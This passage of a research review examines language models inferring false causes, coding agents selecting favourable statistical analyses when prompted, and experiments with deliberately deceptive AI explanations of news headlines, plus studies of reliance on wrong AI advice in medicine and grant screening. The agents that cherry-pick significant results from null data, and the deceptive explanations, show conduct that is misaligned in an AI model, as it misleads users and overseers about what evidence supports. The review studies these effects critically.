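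Of these, 270 were valid formulas. 159 signals predicted returns significantly and in the expected direction, 103 were too weak, and 8 pointed in the wrong direction. Only 38 of the 159 still helped predict returns when Liu and colleagues tested them against one another. About six to nine of those passed every further filter, and two survived every test. Most of the signals that dropped out repeated effects already known in finance.

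A theory written before the results are known can turn out to be wrong. The theories in Novy-Marx and Velikov's papers could not predict the wrong direction, because the model knew the direction before it wrote them. The agent in Liu and colleagues' study made its first-round predictions without having seen any results, but in later rounds it had seen results from the same data. The share of successful proposals rose from 44% in the first round to 78% in the sixth. The agent may have been learning about markets, or only about this dataset. Holding back part of the data from the agent would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Liu and colleagues chose not to do so.

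### Causes where there are none

The signals in these finance studies had at least passed demanding tests, but language models have also supplied causes for pure coincidences. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024) gave three models summaries of 100 spurious correlations, such as one between UFO sightings in Utah and the number of US patents, and asked for news headlines. GPT-4o-Mini implied a cause in 35% of its headlines and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 34%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was lower, close to the 22% that an earlier study found in press releases written by people.

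All three models implied causes more often when the user wrongly described the finding as causal. One resulting headline was "Will Smith Movies: The Surprising Force Behind Kosovo's Electricity Surge". However, the instructions asked for catchy headlines, which encourages people to exaggerate too.

Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, studied how such errors could arise in training. They trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on statements about invented events, such as "event 1 preceded event 2". At first the model treated whichever event the text mentioned first as the cause. When Joshi and colleagues varied the order of mention, the model treated the event that happened first as the cause, which is the fallacy of assuming that one event caused another because it came before it.

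In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave language models a test that psychologists use on people. They wrote 1,000 medical scenarios in which a treatment made no difference. In a typical case, 40% of the patients who took a pill recovered, and so did 40% of those who didn't. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the right answer was always 0. The average ratings were 76 for GPT-4o-Mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o-Mini never answered 0, and Gemini did so in about a fifth of cases. The rating scale may explain some of the error, since a model that avoids extreme answers will never choose 0. The models also weren't told to reason step by step.

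All the models in these three studies date from 2024 or earlier. The 2026 survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* finds that current models do well on simple yes-or-no questions about causes in short texts, but worse on long texts in which an event has several causes of different strengths. Some models in the Qwen family make the opposite error and fail to infer a cause that the text supports. The tendency to infer unsupported causes therefore seems to be fading, at least in simple cases. But a model that recognizes a coincidence can still present it as an impressive finding when a user asks for one.

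### One dataset, opposite conclusions

Researchers can test this directly with coding agents, which are language models that can open files and write and run programs. These agents can carry out a whole statistical analysis, which involves many reasonable choices, such as which people to include, which outcome to measure and what else to adjust for. Human experts make these choices differently from one another. When 29 teams analysed the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, 20 found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not.

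Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 AI analyses of three datasets, including the one on referees. They used four models and gave each agent one of five sets of instructions. Some instructions were neutral, some called the hypothesis plausible or implausible, and some told the agent to look for supporting results. The strongest version openly encouraged the agent to keep trying analyses until one supported the hypothesis. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking instructions than under the most sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference.

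A second AI system checked each analysis and rejected a third of them, including 57% of those produced under the strongest instructions. Excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the gap between the results from different instructions but did not eliminate it.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and added only a short paragraph saying what the agent already believed about the question. The four questions included whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for health. Twenty agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 took each side of each question. Each agent tried 100 analyses in ten rounds and chose one to report.

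AI agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while agents with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report that it lowers support. The average gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who analyzed the same data. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues scrambled the data to remove any real connection between immigration and welfare attitudes.

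The two sides got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged as they continued. When a simple analysis gave a negative estimate, an anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration reduces support. A pro-immigration agent attributed an almost identical estimate to other differences between countries, then adjusted for them. Both responses are defensible. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the final analyses, and at least two of three human experts agreed for 31 of the 40 they checked. Each run of 100 analyses took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

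Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, tested newer models on the same immigration question and got a different result. Telling the agents that they believed immigration reduces support for social policy had no clear effect on their estimates or conclusions. When told to select the defensible results that best matched that hypothesis, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, declared it supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. With the same instruction, OpenAI's agent, Codex, went only from 3 to 5.

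Claude Code's estimates hardly changed between the two conditions, but its interpretation of them did. Without the instruction, it often set a rule in advance, such as requiring at least four of six results to be negative and significant, and half of its conclusions referred to such a rule. With the instruction, only 2 of 20 did. This is close to a pure case of model persuasion, because the agent gave a new interpretation of nearly the same numbers.

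Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, help reconcile these findings. They repeated Miao and colleagues' immigration experiment and again found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed its assigned belief, but the effect disappeared with the more recent Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna.

They then asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" about an employment programme. The data were simulated, and the programme had no effect on anything. An analysis fixed in advance would find a significant effect about 5% of the time. The agents reported one far more often:

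| Model | Share of reports with a significant effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

The analyses GPT-6-Luna chose were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran them on fresh data, the analyses found an effect only 4% to 6% of the time, about as often as they should. The error came from how the agent chose them. When the researchers reran the agent on random samples, each containing a tenth of the original data, it picked the same analysis again in 10% of the samples where that analysis looked at least as impressive as before, and in only 0.3% of the others.

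This selection can favour a striking result over a welcome one. In another test, a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank asked GPT-6-Luna for the most compelling finding about immigration and welfare. The agent tried six outcomes and reported the one with the clearest negative estimate, which the think tank was unlikely to want. Agents do not always select results this way. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked for the most statistically compelling result from a well-known minimum wage dataset, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined, explaining that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence".

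### Keeping the best of many stories

The simulated employment programme had nine outcomes, each measured at two dates. If these 18 results were independent, at least one would be significant by chance in 60% of datasets (1 − 0.95¹⁸). Reaching GPT-6-Luna's 98% would take about 76 independent analyses. A human analyst would need weeks to run that many, but an agent can try different outcomes, groups of people and adjustments in minutes.

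Passing the adoption rule is much weaker evidence that a story is true if the story was chosen as the best of a hundred, because a large enough pool will usually contain one that fits well even if all of them are false. Receivers could allow for this only if they knew about the other 99 stories, and they seldom do.

Reading the final report carefully doesn't solve the problem. The reviewers in Miao and colleagues' study could judge whether an analysis was reasonable, but they couldn't see how many others the agent had tried. Registering an analysis in advance also protects less than it used to, because a researcher can run and revise an analysis with a language model as often as they like, as *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out.

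Agents make it easier to record the search. Miao and colleagues logged every analysis, so they could trace how the two sides diverged. But whoever runs the agent decides whether anyone else sees the log. On the immigration question, 4,392 of the logged analyses passed review, and 71% gave a negative estimate. Someone who read only a typical report from a pro-immigration agent would have seen a single positive estimate.

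## False explanations and belief in false claims

False explanations are easy to generate, but they do harm only if people believe them. Danry and colleagues tested whether people do most directly, in an experiment with news headlines that separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of a "true" or "false" label alone.

### A verdict with and without a reason

In the experiment, 589 US participants each judged 20 headlines, giving 11,780 final ratings. They rated each headline from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw the AI feedback, and could then revise their rating. About half of the participants saw only labels, and the rest saw labels with explanations. Both groups received both honest and deceptive feedback, and learned only at the end that some of it had been deceptive.

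Danry and colleagues generated the explanations with GPT-3, giving it twelve examples drawn from verdicts by journalists at the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The model then wrote five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines. A program ranked them by how closely they matched the headline in meaning and how little they repeated themselves. The researchers checked the facts and logic of the top-ranked ones, dropped those that did not fit their category, and removed others at random to balance the set. This left 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The two kinds did not differ significantly in length, tone, reading level or subjectivity.

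Even after this selection, some of the explanations were poor. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), lists all the explanations. One supports the false headline that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantanamo Bay by describing a photo of a dead man who is in his underwear but also wearing an orange shirt and black pants. Some honest explanations were also weak, such as one arguing that Anthony Fauci did not win the Nobel Peace Prize because Barack Obama won it in 2009.

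Danry and colleagues report that a deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. They report that a deceptive explanation added another 0.32 and 0.72 points. But the figures for true headlines overstate the fall in belief, because they are interaction terms from a regression. The 1.72 is the change in the gap between true and false headlines. With honest labels, people rated true headlines 1.94 points higher than false ones. With deceptive labels the gap shrank to 0.22, which is 1.72 less. Adding up the published coefficients gives these average ratings:

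| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest label with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Deceptive label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Deceptive label with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Compared with honest labels, deceptive labels raised ratings of false headlines by 0.71 points on a scale from 1 to 5 and lowered ratings of true ones by 1.01. Adding an explanation to a deceptive label moved both ratings another 0.25 points in the wrong direction. This change was small, and the label had most of the effect, but the explanation reversed which headlines people rated higher. People who saw only deceptive labels still rated true headlines slightly higher than false ones, while people who also saw the explanations rated the false ones higher. All four averages for deceptive feedback were below 3, the middle of the scale, so people on average doubted both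 true and false headlines.

The paper's title refers to another result, that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Honest explanations changed ratings by an average of 0.39 points for false headlines and 0.54 for true ones, while deceptive explanations changed them by 0.68 and 0.94. Danry and colleagues did not preregister this comparison, and it does not show that falsehoods are more convincing in themselves. The published figures imply that first ratings averaged about 2.0 for false headlines and 3.3 for true ones, so people already leaned the right way. Someone who first rates a false headline 2 can go down by only one point after an honest explanation, but up by three after a deceptive one. Headlines that people are undecided about at first would give a fairer comparison.

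The size of the effect with a current assistant is uncertain. Today's models write far better than GPT-3, which should make their false explanations more persuasive. They also make fewer factual errors and have stronger safeguards, although Danry and colleagues point out that users can get around the safeguards. The AI in the experiment was wrong about half the time. People may rely more on an assistant that is usually right, so its rare errors could mislead them more.

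### Which people and which explanations

Danry and colleagues gave participants three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to question a tempting wrong answer. In earlier research, people who scored well were better at spotting fake news. In this experiment, scores had no significant relation to the effect of deceptive labels or explanations. However, three questions are a crude measure, and the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

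People who said they trusted AI more were more influenced by deceptive labels, but trust did not significantly change how much the explanations added to that influence. Participants answered the trust questions after the task, so following the AI may have led them to report more trust.

When a headline was false, deceptive explanations had a larger effect on people who considered themselves knowledgeable about its topic than on others. Danry and colleagues suggest that overconfidence explains this. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so the explanation itself may have made them feel knowledgeable. That would fit the evidence that AI explanations increase people's feeling of understanding.

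The logic of an explanation seemed to affect belief in false headlines. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label is right. For example, GPT-3 defended the false headline that Elon Musk had offered to buy and delete Facebook by stating that he had offered to buy it. They classed this explanation as valid, although it is false. They classed the description of the Cheney photo as invalid. Invalid deceptive explanations produced an estimated 0.35 points less belief in false headlines than valid ones (p = 0.02). The difference was not significant for true headlines.

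This result is weaker than it looks because the stimulus list contains only 11 false headlines, four with a valid deceptive explanation and seven with an invalid one. The headlines themselves may also account for part of the difference, since a story about Musk and Facebook is easier to believe than one about a secret hanging. Danry and colleagues write that they analyzed only ratings made with explanations, but the published table gives the total for both groups.

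An exploratory analysis in the 2024 version points in a similar direction. Danry and colleagues had GPT-4, a later model, split each explanation into separate claims and estimate how likely people were to think each claim was true and how likely they were to think it supported the label. Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more when their claims scored higher for support, but the scores for truth had no significant relation to belief. This may be because readers can judge whether a reason fits a conclusion but can't easily check whether the reason is true. However, GPT-4's scores only estimate what readers thought.

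Longer explanations were not more persuasive. When a deceptive explanation was used to discredit a true headline, each extra word was associated with a rating 0.03 points higher, so longer explanations were less effective. For false headlines, length made no significant difference. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, but their participants were not comparing the explanation with a headline they had already judged.

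### No added effect on trivia

The 2024 version reports 1,192 participants instead of 589 because it adds a second group, who judged trivia statements such as "Monaco is the smallest country in the world". (The paper lists 589 and 610 members for the two groups, which makes 1,199, and does not explain the difference.) The trivia group followed the same procedure, again with explanations from GPT-3.

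Deceptive labels had a larger effect on trivia than on headlines. Compared with honest labels, they raised ratings of false statements by 1.19 points and lowered ratings of true ones by 1.38. Deceptive explanations had no additional effect on ratings of false statements. They lowered ratings of true ones by another 0.18 points, but the related interaction term was not statistically significant.

Danry and colleagues suggest that people have little at stake in trivia and will accept a verdict without a reason, but care more about news and want to know why. This is plausible, but the researchers thought of it after seeing the results. The label may instead have already shifted people's beliefs so much that the explanation had less to add. The trivia items also contained errors. The stimulus list marks the statement that Bugatti cars are made in Italy as false, but the honest explanation it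 gives begins by calling the statement true.

In both experiments, a wrong verdict from an AI system changed people's beliefs. Adding an explanation had a clear extra effect only for headlines. The popular idea that any reason will persuade people predicts an extra effect for trivia too, as does a simple version of the idea that explanations create a feeling of understanding.

### Evidence from other experiments

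Danry and colleagues asked for deceptive explanations, but an AI system can also produce them by mistake. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues in which ChatGPT 3.5 checked 40 political headlines, half of them true. It identified 90% of the false headlines as false, but it also called 20% of the true headlines false and was unsure about 65% of them. Any reasons it gave for calling a true headline false were therefore deceptive explanations.

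*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra et al., 2025) tested how the detail and confidence of AI responses affect their influence. The 304 participants rated factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100%, read an AI response and rated them again. Detailed responses contained more facts, statistics and sources, and confident ones used words such as "clearly" or "proven". Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident responses also moved people towards the AI's position, but were less likely to make them change sides.

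These results support the finding that a verdict is more influential when it comes with reasons, including for factual claims. However, participants also moved away from the AI's position surprisingly often. In many of these cases, they had misunderstood which position the response supported.

The second experiment used newer models and found much less cause for concern. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge whether answers from DeepSeek R1, a model released in 2025, were right. The questions were difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had some background in the subjects but were unlikely to solve the problems themselves. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. Some saw only the answers, and others also saw explanations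 arguing that each answer was right, which another DeepSeek model wrote afterwards.

With the explanation, people accepted 66.0% of the answers, up from 57.3%. But the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell slightly, from 47.3% to 43.9%. The published accuracy figures imply that acceptance rose from 61% to 75% for right answers, but only from about 53% to 58% for wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures suggest that the explanations helped a little, though each group had only 25 people and the difference could be chance.

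Palod and colleagues' explanations supported answers that a model had reached while genuinely trying to solve the problem. When such an answer is wrong, its explanation may contain a gap that a careful reader can notice. Danry and colleagues selected their deceptive explanations from several attempts, as a propagandist could. The two experiments therefore test different things, and a small effect in one does not refute the other.

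### What people learn from a wrong explanation

A false explanation may do more lasting damage when people use it to learn. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested this by taking the AI away. They asked 160 people in the United States to sort photographs of buildings into three architectural styles: Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. Everyone first read a description of each style and classified six buildings without help. Then, in four groups of 40, they classified twelve more, followed by another six without help. At the end, they described and explained each style in their own words.

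One group had no AI support. GPT-4o gave the other three the correct style for each of the twelve buildings. One of these groups saw only the style, another also saw a correct explanation, and the third also saw an incorrect one. The incorrect explanations pointed to features visible in the photograph but gave reasons that belonged to a different style. Earlier research had suggested that pairing correct advice with an incorrect explanation can mislead people. Cabitza and Natali (2024), for example, found that misleading explanations influenced people solving logic puzzles even when the advice was right.

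| Group | Correct during the main task | Correct afterwards, without help | Score for explaining the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice with incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

During the main task, people who received incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people who received correct ones. They sometimes rejected correct advice, perhaps because the reason given for it did not match what they had read about the style.

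The results did not support Spitzer and colleagues' prediction that incorrect explanations would also leave people less able to do the task alone. In the final test, people who had seen incorrect explanations scored 2 percentage points lower than those who had seen only advice, a difference well within chance. They scored 9 points lower than people who had seen correct explanations, or about half a building out of six, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.085). They did better than people who had had no AI.

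Spitzer and colleagues nevertheless state in their abstract that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task. They base this partly on how far scores fell once the AI was gone. But all three AI groups had just been shown the right answer, so their scores were bound to fall. Scores fell 13.1 percentage points more than in the no-AI group after incorrect explanations and 12.9 points more after advice alone, which is practically the same. A later paper, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), repeats the claim that incorrect explanations impaired people's independent performance.

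There is better evidence that incorrect explanations affected people's understanding. When participants explained the styles, those who had seen incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for those who had seen only advice. This difference was barely significant (p = 0.046 after correcting for several comparisons), and the incorrect-explanation group did not differ significantly from the other two groups. A language model graded the answers and agreed fairly well with two human graders.

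This pattern makes sense if people learned to recognize the styles from the correctly labeled photographs but learned the wrong reasons from the text. Such a person can identify an Art Deco building but will wrongly explain what makes it Art Deco. A test that only counts right answers can miss this false mental model, which could still cause problems later, such as when the person sees an unusual building or teaches someone else.

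The whole session took about 15 minutes on average, so "afterwards" means a few minutes later. The experiment cannot show whether the wrong reasons last for weeks. It also provides little evidence about learning from an assistant that gets both the answer and the reason wrong, where people could not fall back on correct examples.

Longer experiments have mostly studied AI systems that try to help. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged true and false information with and without a chatbot over four weeks. They were more accurate while using the chatbot, but they did not learn to judge information better on their own. When they judged new items alone after using it, their accuracy fell from week to week, and more steeply than their accuracy at the start of each session.

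Corrections can also reverse false beliefs that come from an AI system. In a conversation experiment, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that a correction lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 19.2 points, to below its level before the AI argued for the theory. The correction included a statement that the AI had misled people and a rebuttal of each of its false claims.

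In ordinary use, someone has to notice an error before it can be corrected. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined feedback that language models wrote on statistics exams. Some errors were obvious, such as rejecting an answer because it gave a price as 0.30 euros instead of 30 cents. Others were well-written but wrong explanations of statistical concepts, including eight that confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal variables, whose categories do not. The study did not measure what students learned from these explanations, but a student who is still learning the difference is unlikely to spot the mistake.

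## Explanations and reliance on wrong AI advice

Doctors, loan officers and grant reviewers who receive AI advice have to decide case by case whether to follow it. Designers of AI systems hoped that explanations would help people notice when the reasons for a recommendation were bad. The person and the AI together could then be more accurate than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

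Some early studies seemed to show that explanations improve people's judgement, but only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the people and the best human-AI team. People in that position do best by always agreeing with the AI, so anything that makes them agree more often looks like better judgement. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used AI systems about as accurate as the participants, on two sets of product reviews and a set of law school admission questions. The AI's help improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

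Language models can now turn technical explanations into readable prose. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, note that such texts score highly for plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility. These scores don't measure whether the texts help people make better decisions. Testing that requires an experiment in which some of the AI's advice is right and some is wrong.

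### Neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive reasons

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with 320 people. Half judged from census records whether each person earned more than a certain amount, and the other half judged whether secondary school students had passed a course. In both tasks, participants saw a table of facts, such as age, education or weekly study time, and a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. GPT-4o was right on roughly three-quarters of the census records and two-thirds of the students.

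Each task had four groups of 40 participants. One group saw only the prediction, and the other three also saw an explanation that GPT-4o wrote in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot. Each participant made 20 judgements, rated their confidence in each from 1 to 7, and then learned the right answer.

Marusich and colleagues had registered predictions that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often, lower their accuracy, and make their confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right.

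Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of support (p = 0.44), but reliance did (p = 0.03), though not in the expected order. People who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. The increase was less certain for persuasive explanations and tapered off for extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. The extreme texts contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so they may have tested reactions to overselling more than to a strong argument.

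People can follow a mostly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate, because each extra wrong prediction they follow cancels out an extra right one. If the AI is right on 14 of 20 cases, following one more right prediction raises the share of right predictions followed by 7 percentage points (one in 14), while following one more wrong prediction raises the share of wrong predictions followed by 17 points (one in 6). Accuracy therefore stays the same only if the share of wrong predictions followed rises more than twice as much as the share of right ones.

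In an exploratory analysis that separated right predictions from wrong ones, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions had risen at least as much as reliance on right ones. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones in every group, but the difference was clearest when they saw no explanation. The accuracy result does not rule out a small benefit. If reliance on both kinds of prediction had risen by 5 points, accuracy would have risen by about 2, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

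Explanations had no noticeable effect on how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. People took much longer to answer when shown an extremely persuasive explanation, with wide variation between individuals. They may have used some of the extra time to finish reading, because the timer started once the whole text was on the screen, and the words appeared at about 16 per second on average, faster than most people read.

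Marusich and colleagues also measured the share of participants who were more accurate than the AI. It was 30% with the prediction alone, 31% with neutral explanations, and 23% and 24% with the two persuasive styles. These differences were not statistically significant.

The explanations in this experiment all supported GPT-4o's actual prediction, and none was meant to deceive, unlike those in the headline experiment by Danry and colleagues. Marusich and colleagues also had newer models write explanations from the same prompts. These explanations were similar, so the researchers expect similar results, but they have not tested this with people.

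### Wrong rejections in a field experiment

Someone predicting a stranger's income for $5 has little reason to check carefully. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied people with more at stake, in a real selection process at MIT Solve, which runs annual challenges for social ventures with up to $1 million in funding. In the 2024 challenge, on health equity, 72 experts and 156 community screeners reviewed 48 of the submissions and decided which should advance.

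Screeners reviewed some submissions without AI. For others, they saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the submission, either alone ("black-box" advice) or with a written rationale ("narrative" advice). Each screener worked under two of these three conditions. The rubric included objective criteria, which screeners could check against facts, and subjective criteria, which called for an opinion.

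In the first version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), screeners with AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a submission than those without it. When GPT-4 objected on objective grounds, screeners were about as likely to follow advice that came with a rationale ("narrative" advice) as advice that came without one ("black-box" advice), with no significant difference between the two. When it objected on subjective grounds, they followed narrative advice 12 percentage points more often. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

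Following advice more often is a mistake only if the advice is bad, so later versions of the paper examined decision quality. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), which covers 3,002 decisions, reports that screeners with either kind of AI advice did better than those with none. Screeners followed narrative advice more often than black-box advice but did not make better decisions with it.

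By 2026 the results looked worse for explanations. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, presented an abstract to the innovation research group TECHNIS that compares the screeners' decisions with those of independent experts. Black-box advice improved decision quality, but narrative advice did not. Screeners disproportionately followed narrative advice to reject submissions, which the researchers call asymmetric compliance. This substantially increased false negatives, meaning submissions that the screeners rejected but the experts would have passed.

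In both the 2025 and 2026 versions, the rationale did not improve the quality of decisions, but the versions differ on whether advice with a rationale was better than no AI at all. The experts are also an imperfect standard. There were four of them, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology firm's summary of the paper. A rejection counts as "wrong" if they disagreed with it, and nobody yet knows which of the 48 ideas will work.

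Okoone also reports that wrong acceptances fell as wrong rejections rose. Whether this is a good trade depends on the task. When a screener wrongly passes a weak idea, the next reviewer loses some time, but wrongly rejecting a good idea may end its chances. In fraud detection, where missing a bad case can be the more harmful error, extra caution may be welcome.

The researchers attribute the asymmetry partly to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. Rejection also keeps things as they are and is easy to defend, especially when the AI has already provided a justification. The paper, as quoted in Wright (2026), *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes narratives as "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The first version's data on mouse clicks fit this only in part. Screeners who engaged more with an objective reason for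 rejection were more likely to overrule it, especially when they had a rationale to read. They may have found a flaw by looking closely, or they may have already disagreed and looked for reasons to support their view.

### The AI's confidence and the user's

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and that probability is often a useful guide to whether the answer is right. But the model's explanation can leave this information out. The model may assign a probability of 95% to its answer to one question and 55% to its answer to another, yet explain both in the same confident tone.

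Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely each of a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions was to be right, and compared these estimates with the model's own probabilities. People's estimates were further from the model's true accuracy than its own probabilities were, mostly because people overestimated it. The researchers call this difference the calibration gap.

They also found a discrimination gap, in which people were worse than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. Both gaps narrowed when the wording of an explanation matched the model's confidence, which suggests that people judge an answer by the tone of its explanation when they have little other evidence. Longer explanations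 affect confidence in a similar way.

A more recent experiment by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues, described in SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), compared explanations with the model's estimate of its own accuracy. People caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when they saw a fluent explanation and 37.5% when they saw only the estimate. The first version of the paper, "The Persuasion Paradox", presented this as a general danger of fluent explanations.

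In August 2026 Cohen and colleagues published a revision with a new title and more cautious conclusions. The two percentages stayed the same, but the differences between the four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). A gap of that size could still be real, but another experiment is needed to confirm it. They conclude that no single kind of support works best for every task.

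### Skin lesions and radiology scans

The clearest evidence about wrong advice comes from a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, including laypeople and primary care doctors, diagnosed skin conditions from images. Some saw only the AI's diagnosis, and others also saw a language model's explanation or images of similar conditions.

According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), wrong AI diagnoses lowered laypeople's accuracy by 14.6% without an explanation and by 21.1% with one. Correct diagnoses with an explanation raised accuracy by 13.4%, more than correct diagnoses alone did. Explanations also often made laypeople more confident in wrong answers.

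If these figures are percentage points measured against people's unaided accuracy, explained advice helps laypeople on average only if the AI is right more than about 61% of the time. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that laypeople's overall accuracy improved, largely because they deferred to the AI, and that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Errors in a vague explanation may be harder to catch because it gives the reader fewer statements to compare with the image.

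The doctors resisted wrong advice much better. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the influence of explanations as fading "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training. AI help improved doctors' accuracy by 25.8% when they saw only the diagnosis and by 17.7% when they also saw an explanation. The difference was not statistically significant, according to DHInsights, although MIT IMES presents it as doctors doing best without explanations. Explanations did give doctors a better sense of when their own answers were right.

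A randomized experiment with specialists had a more favourable result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

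| Format of the advice | GPT-4's diagnoses that were right (of 20) | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 15 | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 13 (first on the list) | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 | +12.2 points | 30% |

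Where the last column gives a range, the lower figure is for wrong diagnoses with correct explanations, and the higher figure is for wrong diagnoses with wrong explanations.

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis (p = 0.04). They followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it (last column), which does not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning helps doctors find and correct the AI's errors. Some of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when it gave its reasoning. The advantage remained in an analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. It was not significant in the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, though leaving out the other cases also removes much of the data.

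These results are better than those for laypeople, because the reasoning did not make radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. The ranked list did badly, even though it showed radiologists alternatives to the wrong diagnosis. Length cannot explain the difference, since the list was about as long as the step-by-step reasoning (roughly 210 words versus 190). The exact percentages mean little because each format had only four to seven wrong diagnoses, and these were not always in the same cases.

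### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Explanations help people catch AI errors in some tasks but not in others. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that this depends on how much effort checking takes. A person with AI advice can do the task alone, accept the answer, or use the explanation to check it, and chooses by weighing the effort of each option against the potential gain. If checking takes as much work as the task itself, the explanation saves no effort, and accepting the answer is the only easy option.

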